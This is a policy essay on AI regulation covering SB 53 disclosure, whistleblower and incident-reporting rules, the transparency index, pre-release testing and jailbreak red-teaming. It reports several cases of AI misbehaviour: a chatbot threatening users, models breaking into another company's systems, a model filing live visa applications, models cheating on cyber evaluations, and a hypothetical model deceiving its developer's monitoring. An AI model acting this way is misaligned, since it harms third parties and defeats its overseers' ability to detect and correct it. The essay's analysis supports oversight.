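The internet's designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, released a program that was meant to count the machines on the internet but compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became much harder to fix as the network grew. The lesson that early design choices last is sound, but the California report's estimates of the damage are inconsistent.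 It puts the annual damage to the United States at "millions of dollars" but consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

Tobacco companies had their own research confirming that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that emphasized doubt. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, yet the first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Under a 1998 legal settlement, the companies paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

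The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, received a report in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 it published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could halt world economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these two industries that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should check their claims.

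The successful safeguards are more ordinary. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States has required belts in new cars since 1968. Seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades without making cars less useful. California's building code limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, which hasn't stopped builders from putting up houses. Pesticide regulators study toxicity, reconsider products as the science changes, and grant emergency exemptions to protect crops.

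Bommasani and colleagues add caveats. They don't claim that AI companies share tobacco companies' motives, and they note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. They also point out that a state can enforce a building code within its borders, while software crosses borders easily, and that people can protect themselves with a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

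The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The writers looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so they were unlikely to pick a technology that frightened people and then proved harmless. All six cases involve a real danger. A fair test of early action would also include false alarms and expensive rules that prevented nothing. Without them, the comparison can show that delay is sometimes disastrous, but not how often early action is worth its cost.

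The successes also partly support waiting. Governments required seat belts after people had already died in car crashes, and building codes improved through "significant trial and error". Pesticide regulation is a better precedent for acting early, but toxicologists have more mature tests than AI researchers do.

The tobacco and fossil fuel cases are most convincing as arguments for disclosure, because in both cases companies had important evidence and hid it. Disclosure cannot provide evidence that nobody has, such as evidence about the chance of losing control of a future system, so a government may also have to pay for research.

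### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Companies that can exploit doubt may call for more evidence as a way to avoid regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument by printing three pleas for caution with their subjects blanked out. The pleas, about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and AI in 2024, are hard to tell apart. But their similarity doesn't show who is right about AI, because people would make much the same plea if the danger were imaginary.

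Their better argument is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others. Even a good safety record can mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch ended in disaster.

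Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports help produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

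One of the works they criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen others. It argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues call its proposed milestones too vague to be workable and complain that five of its authors did not disclose ties to companies.

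The two sides agree on more than this suggests. The California report, which Bommasani and Li both worked on, recommends evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce information for later decisions. Its proposals overlap with Casper's list. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies can build or release.

Process rules have drawbacks, though. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which seems fair for registering a model. But their list also includes independent risk assessments, which could be expensive for a small company and delay a release. They say the leading developers have already promised to do much of this, but that doesn't help smaller ones. The public may also learn little from the required reports if lawyers write them to reveal as little as possible.

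Other critics worry that speculation will lead to costly rules. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at almost any mental task) because there are no past data to check the estimates against. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

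If an imagined catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny, made-up probability can seem to justify any restriction. Warnings can also set an impossible standard. In July 2026, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But science can't give that guarantee for most technologies, so its absence is a weak argument for any particular rule. Restrictions can also backfire, as when a model that refuses every question about software flaws becomes less useful to the engineers trying to fix them.

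But without enough data to estimate a risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Casado's test also depends on someone measuring marginal risk, and companies have little reason to publish bad results unless the law requires it. Rules that generate evidence are therefore a sensible place to start, even for people who doubt the most extreme predictions.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

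A government also needs evidence that its remedy works. In one study, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7 to 21.6 percent, but most people still failed. The United Nations panel found that dozens of measures to govern AI are already in use, but that their real-world effectiveness is rarely assessed.

A panel could use the following procedure:

1. State the harm as a claim that someone could test. "AI helps terrorists" is too vague. "A novice with this model is more likely to complete this task than a novice with a search engine" is much better.
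2. List the evidence for and against the claim, with its date, the model involved and who paid for the work. Give less weight to reassuring results from models that are now out of date.
3. Judge how severe the harm would be, and whether anyone could reverse it, separately from how likely it is.
4. Estimate how well the proposed measure would work, and what it would cost if the danger proved imaginary.
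5. Choose the least costly measure that would make a real difference, using the table below as a guide.
6. Write down what new evidence would justify tightening or relaxing the measure, who will decide, and when.

| State of the evidence | Measures it can usually support | Example, as of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible way for harm to happen, but experts disagree | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and public research | Severe loss of control |
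| Tests show a dangerous ability, but its real-world effect is unclear | Required risk assessments, outside checks and safeguards against that danger | Help with biological weapons |
| Documented cases in which AI contributed to harm | Mandatory safety standards and penalties | AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Well-measured harm and a remedy known to work | Detailed rules, like those in a building code | Few AI risks so far |

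If a harm would be severe and irreversible, a government may reasonably choose a stronger measure than the table suggests. For example, it could require safeguards against biological weapons before anyone has used AI to make one. An expiry date can stop such a measure from outlasting its justification if better evidence is likely to arrive in time. For loss of control, the first conclusive evidence could be the disaster itself, so a scheduled review would be safer than letting the rule lapse.

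## Disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports

A government that wants its rules to generate evidence can require companies to publish facts when they release a model. It can also protect employees who reveal what the company left out, and require a report when something goes wrong.

### What companies should publish

Bommasani and colleagues recommended more openness in five areas:

- Training data: whether the developer copied it from the web, licensed it or paid people to produce it. The answer bears on copyright, on whether someone could have planted harmful material, and on whether the data include images of child sexual abuse.
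- Safety practices: which risks the developer considered, what it did about each one, and why it judged the result safe enough.
- Security: how it stops outsiders and its own staff from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run a copy.
- Tests before release: the results, how much time and access outside testers had, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish.
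- Downstream use: how many people use the model, and for what.

Developers of open-weight models can't easily report how their models are used, because they don't see what people do with downloaded copies. The California group suggested that the websites hosting these models could publish download figures. It also thought most disclosures should go to the public, since journalists, academics and ordinary users often notice harm before officials do. More sensitive facts could go only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

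The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows part of this advice. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a "transparency report" when it releases the model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts that would probably appear on a product page anyway. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These larger companies must review their published safety frameworks every year and justify any material change within 30 days.

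SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

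SB 53 does not require companies to publish where their training data came from or how people use their models. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data. The public also does not see risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the late amendments, an earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public. The change was a significant loss because a company may use its most capable model internally long before anyone outside can examine it.

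### How open the companies are

Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the best measure of corporate openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each company out of 100, based on 100 indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labor and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and its distribution, use and effects.

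| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six |

The California report relied on the 2024 edition of the Index, in which developers' average disclosure scores were 47 percent for risks, 32 percent for data sources, 31 percent for steps to reduce risks and 15 percent for downstream impact. Three of the Index's eight current writers, including Bommasani, also worked on the California report, so the group was partly citing its own members' work.

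*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points, the highest score in the Index's history, and gave xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the models' effects.

Part of the fall in the average from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the indicators, raised the bar for an adequate disclosure, and added four companies that all scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the average would have been about 49.

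Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The tougher criteria probably account for some of those drops.

Most companies publish test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer.

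A company could score well by describing poor practices in detail, so a high score is evidence of disclosure rather than safety. The Index is more useful as evidence about incentives. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, while the best-known developers seem to disclose little more than they need to avoid the bottom of the ranking. Wan and colleagues don't expect market pressure to improve disclosure on several of the topics companies are most secretive about, which is a good argument for requiring it by law.

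### Objections to disclosure

Companies worry about trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that companies can give sensitive facts to the government in confidence if the government can keep them secure. They also argue that the industry's norms are so immature that companies could disclose much more without sacrificing anything important. This seems right for a description of test methods, but it will become less true as companies disclose more, and some details, such as the exact mix of training data, may be valuable because rivals don't know them.

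SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements discourage careless redaction, but the statute does not set up routine checks of whether each redaction was necessary.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A company can safely say that its model sometimes gives dangerous chemistry advice, especially if people already know that other models do. It should not publish the exact prompt that produces the advice until the people who can fix the problem have had time to. Computer security experts have long worked this way, and their experience suggests that hiding flaws doesn't keep systems safe for long.

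In the United States, a company might argue that compulsory disclosure violates its right to free speech. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. A model's release date easily meets the first condition, but a company's opinion on whether the model could help kill thousands of people is more open to dispute. SB 53 reduces this difficulty by letting companies choose their own methods and summarize their own conclusions, but that also makes the disclosures less useful.

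Critics on the other side think disclosure changes nothing, and some scholars call it "transparency washing". SB 53 is vulnerable to this criticism because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by honestly publishing a weak plan. It also has a reason to keep the plan vague, because the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking a promise in it.

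Still, a published plan gives people something to criticize and compare with what the company does. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To prevent transparency washing, the California group said a government should decide in advance how it will use the information. If no official has the job of reading the frameworks and proposing changes, the critics will probably be right.

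### Protecting people who speak up

A company decides what goes into its own disclosures, so employees may be the only people who can reveal what it omitted. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A whistleblower law has to specify whom it protects, what they may reveal and whom they may tell.

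Bommasani and colleagues did not take a position on whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors as well as employees. Covering both would bring more problems to light, but companies would have to create extra reporting channels. Many existing laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, yet a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues did suggest that legislators consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk. The reporting channel should be clear and secure, and might lead to the company's board or a government office.

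SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting. The employee may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem, but the law does not list journalists among the permitted recipients.

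Large developers must also let people report problems anonymously inside the company. They have to update the whistleblower every month and tell each officer and director about reports every quarter, except for reports in which that officer or director is accused.

If a company punishes an employee for speaking up, the employee can sue. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This is a strong protection because employers can usually find another reason to fire someone.

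SB 53 also partly closes the gap that the California group identified. Large developers must now comply with their own safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a developer for ignoring its framework is reporting illegal conduct.

Whistleblower coverage is much weaker. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025), Senator Scott Wiener described his bill as protecting both employees and contractors. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

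"Illusion" goes too far for a safety researcher on staff, who has a right to sue and a favorable burden of proof, but it is closer to the truth for other people. An engineer on a product team who overhears that colleagues have falsified a safety test is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. But if the engineer reports something dangerous and legal, neither law clearly helps. A contractor hired to test models may know more about their dangers than most of the staff, but SB 53's whistleblower clause doesn't cover contractors.

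The high bar for catastrophic risk would also exclude an employee who learns that a chatbot is harming teenagers one at a time, because the harm must come from a single incident. Legislators could fairly easily close the gap in who is covered by protecting anyone who works for a developer, including contractors, while keeping the limits on what they can report and through which channels.

### Designing an incident-reporting system

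Disclosure and whistleblowing reveal what people inside a company already know or suspect. But some problems appear only when a model is in use, so a government also needs a way to hear about those. Bommasani and colleagues break the design of a reporting system into four choices.

The definition of a reportable incident has to be broad enough to cover unexpected events but narrow enough to be useful. The California group advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because systems in other fields have sometimes collected so many trivial reports that officials missed the important ones. A narrow definition also makes reports easier to compare. Officials should then review the reports often and widen the definition as they learn. California legislators took this approach with the state's data-breach law, amending it several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

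This advice can fail if the first definition is so narrow that hardly anything qualifies, because officials will get almost no reports to learn from. They would then have to rely on voluntary reports or the news to find out what they are missing.

A short incident report form encourages people to file quickly, but officials need details to work out the cause. One sensible compromise is to ask for more documents when the incident is more serious. Some systems also keep the reporter's identity secret. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

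The group recommended that reporting be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Developers have the best technical information, and a government can reasonably expect them to learn the rules. Users see harms that developers don't, but it would be impractical to punish millions of people for failing to report them. The United States already accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports of cybersecurity incidents through one website.

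Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that rules for frontier developers cover too little. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Frontier developers might not know about such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. Their argument makes the voluntary half of the system look much more important than it did in 2025.

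Incident reports should go to agencies with the expertise and legal power to act. A hospital regulator, for instance, may be able to deal with a faulty medical chatbot under existing law. Agencies could also share anonymized findings with other developers, whose models may have the same flaw. This work takes staff, and one estimate put the cost of administering mandatory cyber-incident reports to the federal government in the billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably far greater.

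### Why incidents go unreported

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that people will. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting, for example of adverse reactions to vaccines. An AI company that reports an incident usually has more to lose than a doctor who reports a reaction, because the company may face lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation.

Aviation reporting systems offer one remedy by giving people limited immunity from enforcement, so that they can admit a mistake without fear of punishment. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records and lets the state fine a large developer that fails to file one, but it gives no immunity to a company that files. Immunity could let a reckless company escape a penalty by reporting its own mistake. A government could limit immunity to near misses that a company reports promptly, which would protect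 the reports that officials are least likely to get otherwise.

Companies also fail to report some incidents because they haven't noticed them. Matias and Zhang recount that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026, other developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Penalties for late reporting would not have helped with those incidents. A reporting rule works only if companies also keep records of what their models do and search those records for incidents.

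Even a prompt report may not explain much. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that OpenAI notified European authorities about the same breach, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In aviation, by contrast, people expect investigators to establish why a plane crashed, whatever the airline says.

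### What California requires

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
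4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such behavior.

The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for every safety incident.

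Suppose a developer is using a frontier model internally, and on 1 March the model breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer finds out at noon on 3 March. Its duties depend on what else happened:

| Facts | Critical safety incident? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model copied files, repairs cost $20 million, and nobody suffered an injury | Probably not; there was no injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion | None |
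| The model also deceived the developer's monitoring system to hide the break-in | Only if this showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and did not happen in a test meant to provoke deception | 18 March, if it qualifies |
| The developer lost control of the model, which switched off a machine and injured a patient | Yes | 18 March |
| The model injured a patient, and other patients are still in imminent danger | Yes | Noon on 4 March, to an appropriate authority |

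The rules in the first and last rows leave an odd gap. The 24-hour deadline applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, but loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. If the developer finds that its model controls the hospital's ventilators but hasn't yet hurt anyone, SB 53 may not require a report unless the event qualifies because of deception or the scale of the harm. Legislatures write reporting rules partly for companies that would not call the hospital voluntarily, as a sensible company would.

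The omission of near misses was deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the law more generally to tech industry lobbying.

The California group had advised starting with narrow reporting criteria, but it had also suggested giving agencies authority to expand them. SB 53 doesn't give agencies that authority. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, but the statute doesn't require it to review what counts as an incident. Only the legislature can change that definition. The first serious test exposed the problem when the state said that OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging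 Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting.

An incident report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, and may review reports from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. But SB 53 gives the office no specific power to demand further documents or send investigators.

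### What companies have reported so far

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. These will be the first official figures. Only a few companies are large enough to face all of SB 53's duties, so officials may find it hard to say anything useful without revealing which company they mean.

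Companies currently decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026 and began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic had itself reported this to the government. These disclosures are welcome, but the number of incidents reported, like counts of cyberattacks, depends partly on how hard people look for them.

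The federal government has started to build its own reporting system. After Anthropic's disclosure, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that address incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

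A company could soon have to report one incident on several different forms while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, as long as the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so this could reduce companies' paperwork but leave the state unaware of incidents.

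## Testing models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards

If testers find a dangerous ability before release, the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Incident reports, by contrast, reach officials only after something has gone wrong.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as how often it breaks into a practice computer network. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model's safeguards, for instance by looking for wording that gets it to answer a question it should refuse. Trials with human participants measure how much better people perform a task when they have the model. These methods can give different results for the same model. A model might hack as well as a professional, refuse almost every request to do so, and still be of little use to a novice who gets past the refusals but can't tell good advice from bad.

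### A pre-release test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help criminals attack hospitals. This example and its numbers are invented, but several steps follow NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

1. Name the harm. Here, a criminal with little training uses the model to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. France's institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first which results would change somebody's next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

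2. Describe how the harm could come about. The criminal has to find a weakness, get into the network, take over more machines and disable the backups. Testers should work out where criminals usually fail without AI.

3. Choose a measurable proxy. Testers can't attack a real hospital, so they build ten practice networks and count how many the model takes over. They should write down exactly what they are measuring and what they have left out, such as security staff who would notice a break-in. A public set of test questions would be cheaper, but the model may have seen the answers in training. If another AI model grades the results, people should check a sample of its grades.

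4. Bring out the model's best performance, which testers call elicitation. They try different prompts, provide the tools a criminal would have, and record each change. They also need to give the model enough computing power, since AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable models appeared to be. High scores can mislead too. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers should read the records of what the model did as well as its score.

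5. Compare the result with a baseline. Suppose the best freely downloadable model takes over two of the ten networks, and a professional takes over seven in a day. If the new model takes over five, it adds something to what criminals already have, but it is not yet as good as the professional.

6. Decide in advance which result will trigger which action. The developer might commit to releasing the model if it takes over two networks or fewer. At three to six, it would release the model only if red-teamers failed to defeat the safeguards within 200 hours. At seven or more, it would offer the model only to vetted security teams and notify the government. A company that waits for the result before choosing these numbers will be tempted to choose ones that let it launch on time.

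7. Repeat the test after changes. Further training, new tools or a weaker safeguard can all make an old result unreliable. So can a new way of prompting the model, even if the developer has changed nothing.

The proxy is often the weakest part of this procedure. Ten test networks are too few to reliably distinguish a model that takes over two from one that takes over three, and a real hospital may be easier or harder to attack than any of the ten. But a government can at least ask a developer to explain its choice of proxy, and a general assurance that the model is safe is much harder to examine in this way.

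### Attacking the safeguards

Red-teamers often look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safety rules for many different requests. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that the time the institute's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

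This is progress, because needing several hours of expert work to break a safeguard will deter many casual users, though not a well-funded group. But if one person publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without doing that work. In February 2026, AISI also described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If skilled attackers can eventually defeat every safeguard, a regulator learns little from a "pass" or "fail". It needs to know who attacked the model, how long they spent, what access they had and how much dangerous help they got.

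Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this approach on open-weight models of proteins and found in October 2026 that it worked, but that further training might undo it. For open-weight models, a regulator should therefore rely more on capability evaluations, including tests of what the model can do after retraining.

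### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and it refuses every time. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^300 chance of refusing all 300 attempts. If the failure rate is 1 percent, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, which is roughly one in twenty.

The testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. At that rate, a million similar uses would produce 10,000 failures. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass the same test about 74 percent of the time, yet fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

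When a model passes every trial, testers can divide three by the number of trials to get a rough upper limit on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million, which may be practical for short automated questions but not for experts who spend hours on each attempt.

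The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they may not:

- The trials may not be independent. If the testers reword one question 300 times, they have learned a lot about that question and very little about others.
- Attackers choose their requests. A model might fail once in a million ordinary conversations but every time someone uses a particular trick.
- Attackers can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.
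- People may use the model in longer conversations, in other languages or with tools that the testers never gave it.

A low failure rate may be good enough when failure means a chatbot swears, but it is much less reassuring when one failure could help somebody make a weapon.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

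The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, and then the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could use the internet and AI models, including the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that might have blocked their questions.

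Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that scientists do not believe causes disease. Together, these three tasks modeled the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

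The trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the full sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about three-quarters of the time (*P* = 0.759).

But the trial couldn't rule out a large effect either, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

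Some of the other results favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the most informative single estimate in the study, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the range is consistent with no benefit.

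Records of the novices' conversations with the models help explain the modest benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

Novices gained much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The two studies are compatible because a person can find the right answer on a screen and still contaminate cells in the lab. A panel that saw only the computer-based results might overestimate the immediate danger from novices.

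The laboratory trial's results apply only to models from mid-2025. The newest, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in the final week of the trial. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The result also cannot show whether a model released in late 2026 is safe or dangerous. That would require another trial, preferably with more people or easier tasks. The first trial took eight weeks to run and about six more months to reach publication, which illustrates the evidence dilemma.

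### Governments as testers

Governments have reason to test models themselves because they may know secrets about weapons that they can't share with companies, and they don't profit from a model's release. But the main British and American testing programs both depend on companies' cooperation.

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release and uses the results to help companies strengthen their safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI asked for enough time to test a model, check the results and report to the company before release. It also wanted companies not to log its tests, because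 they could train their next models on the questions.

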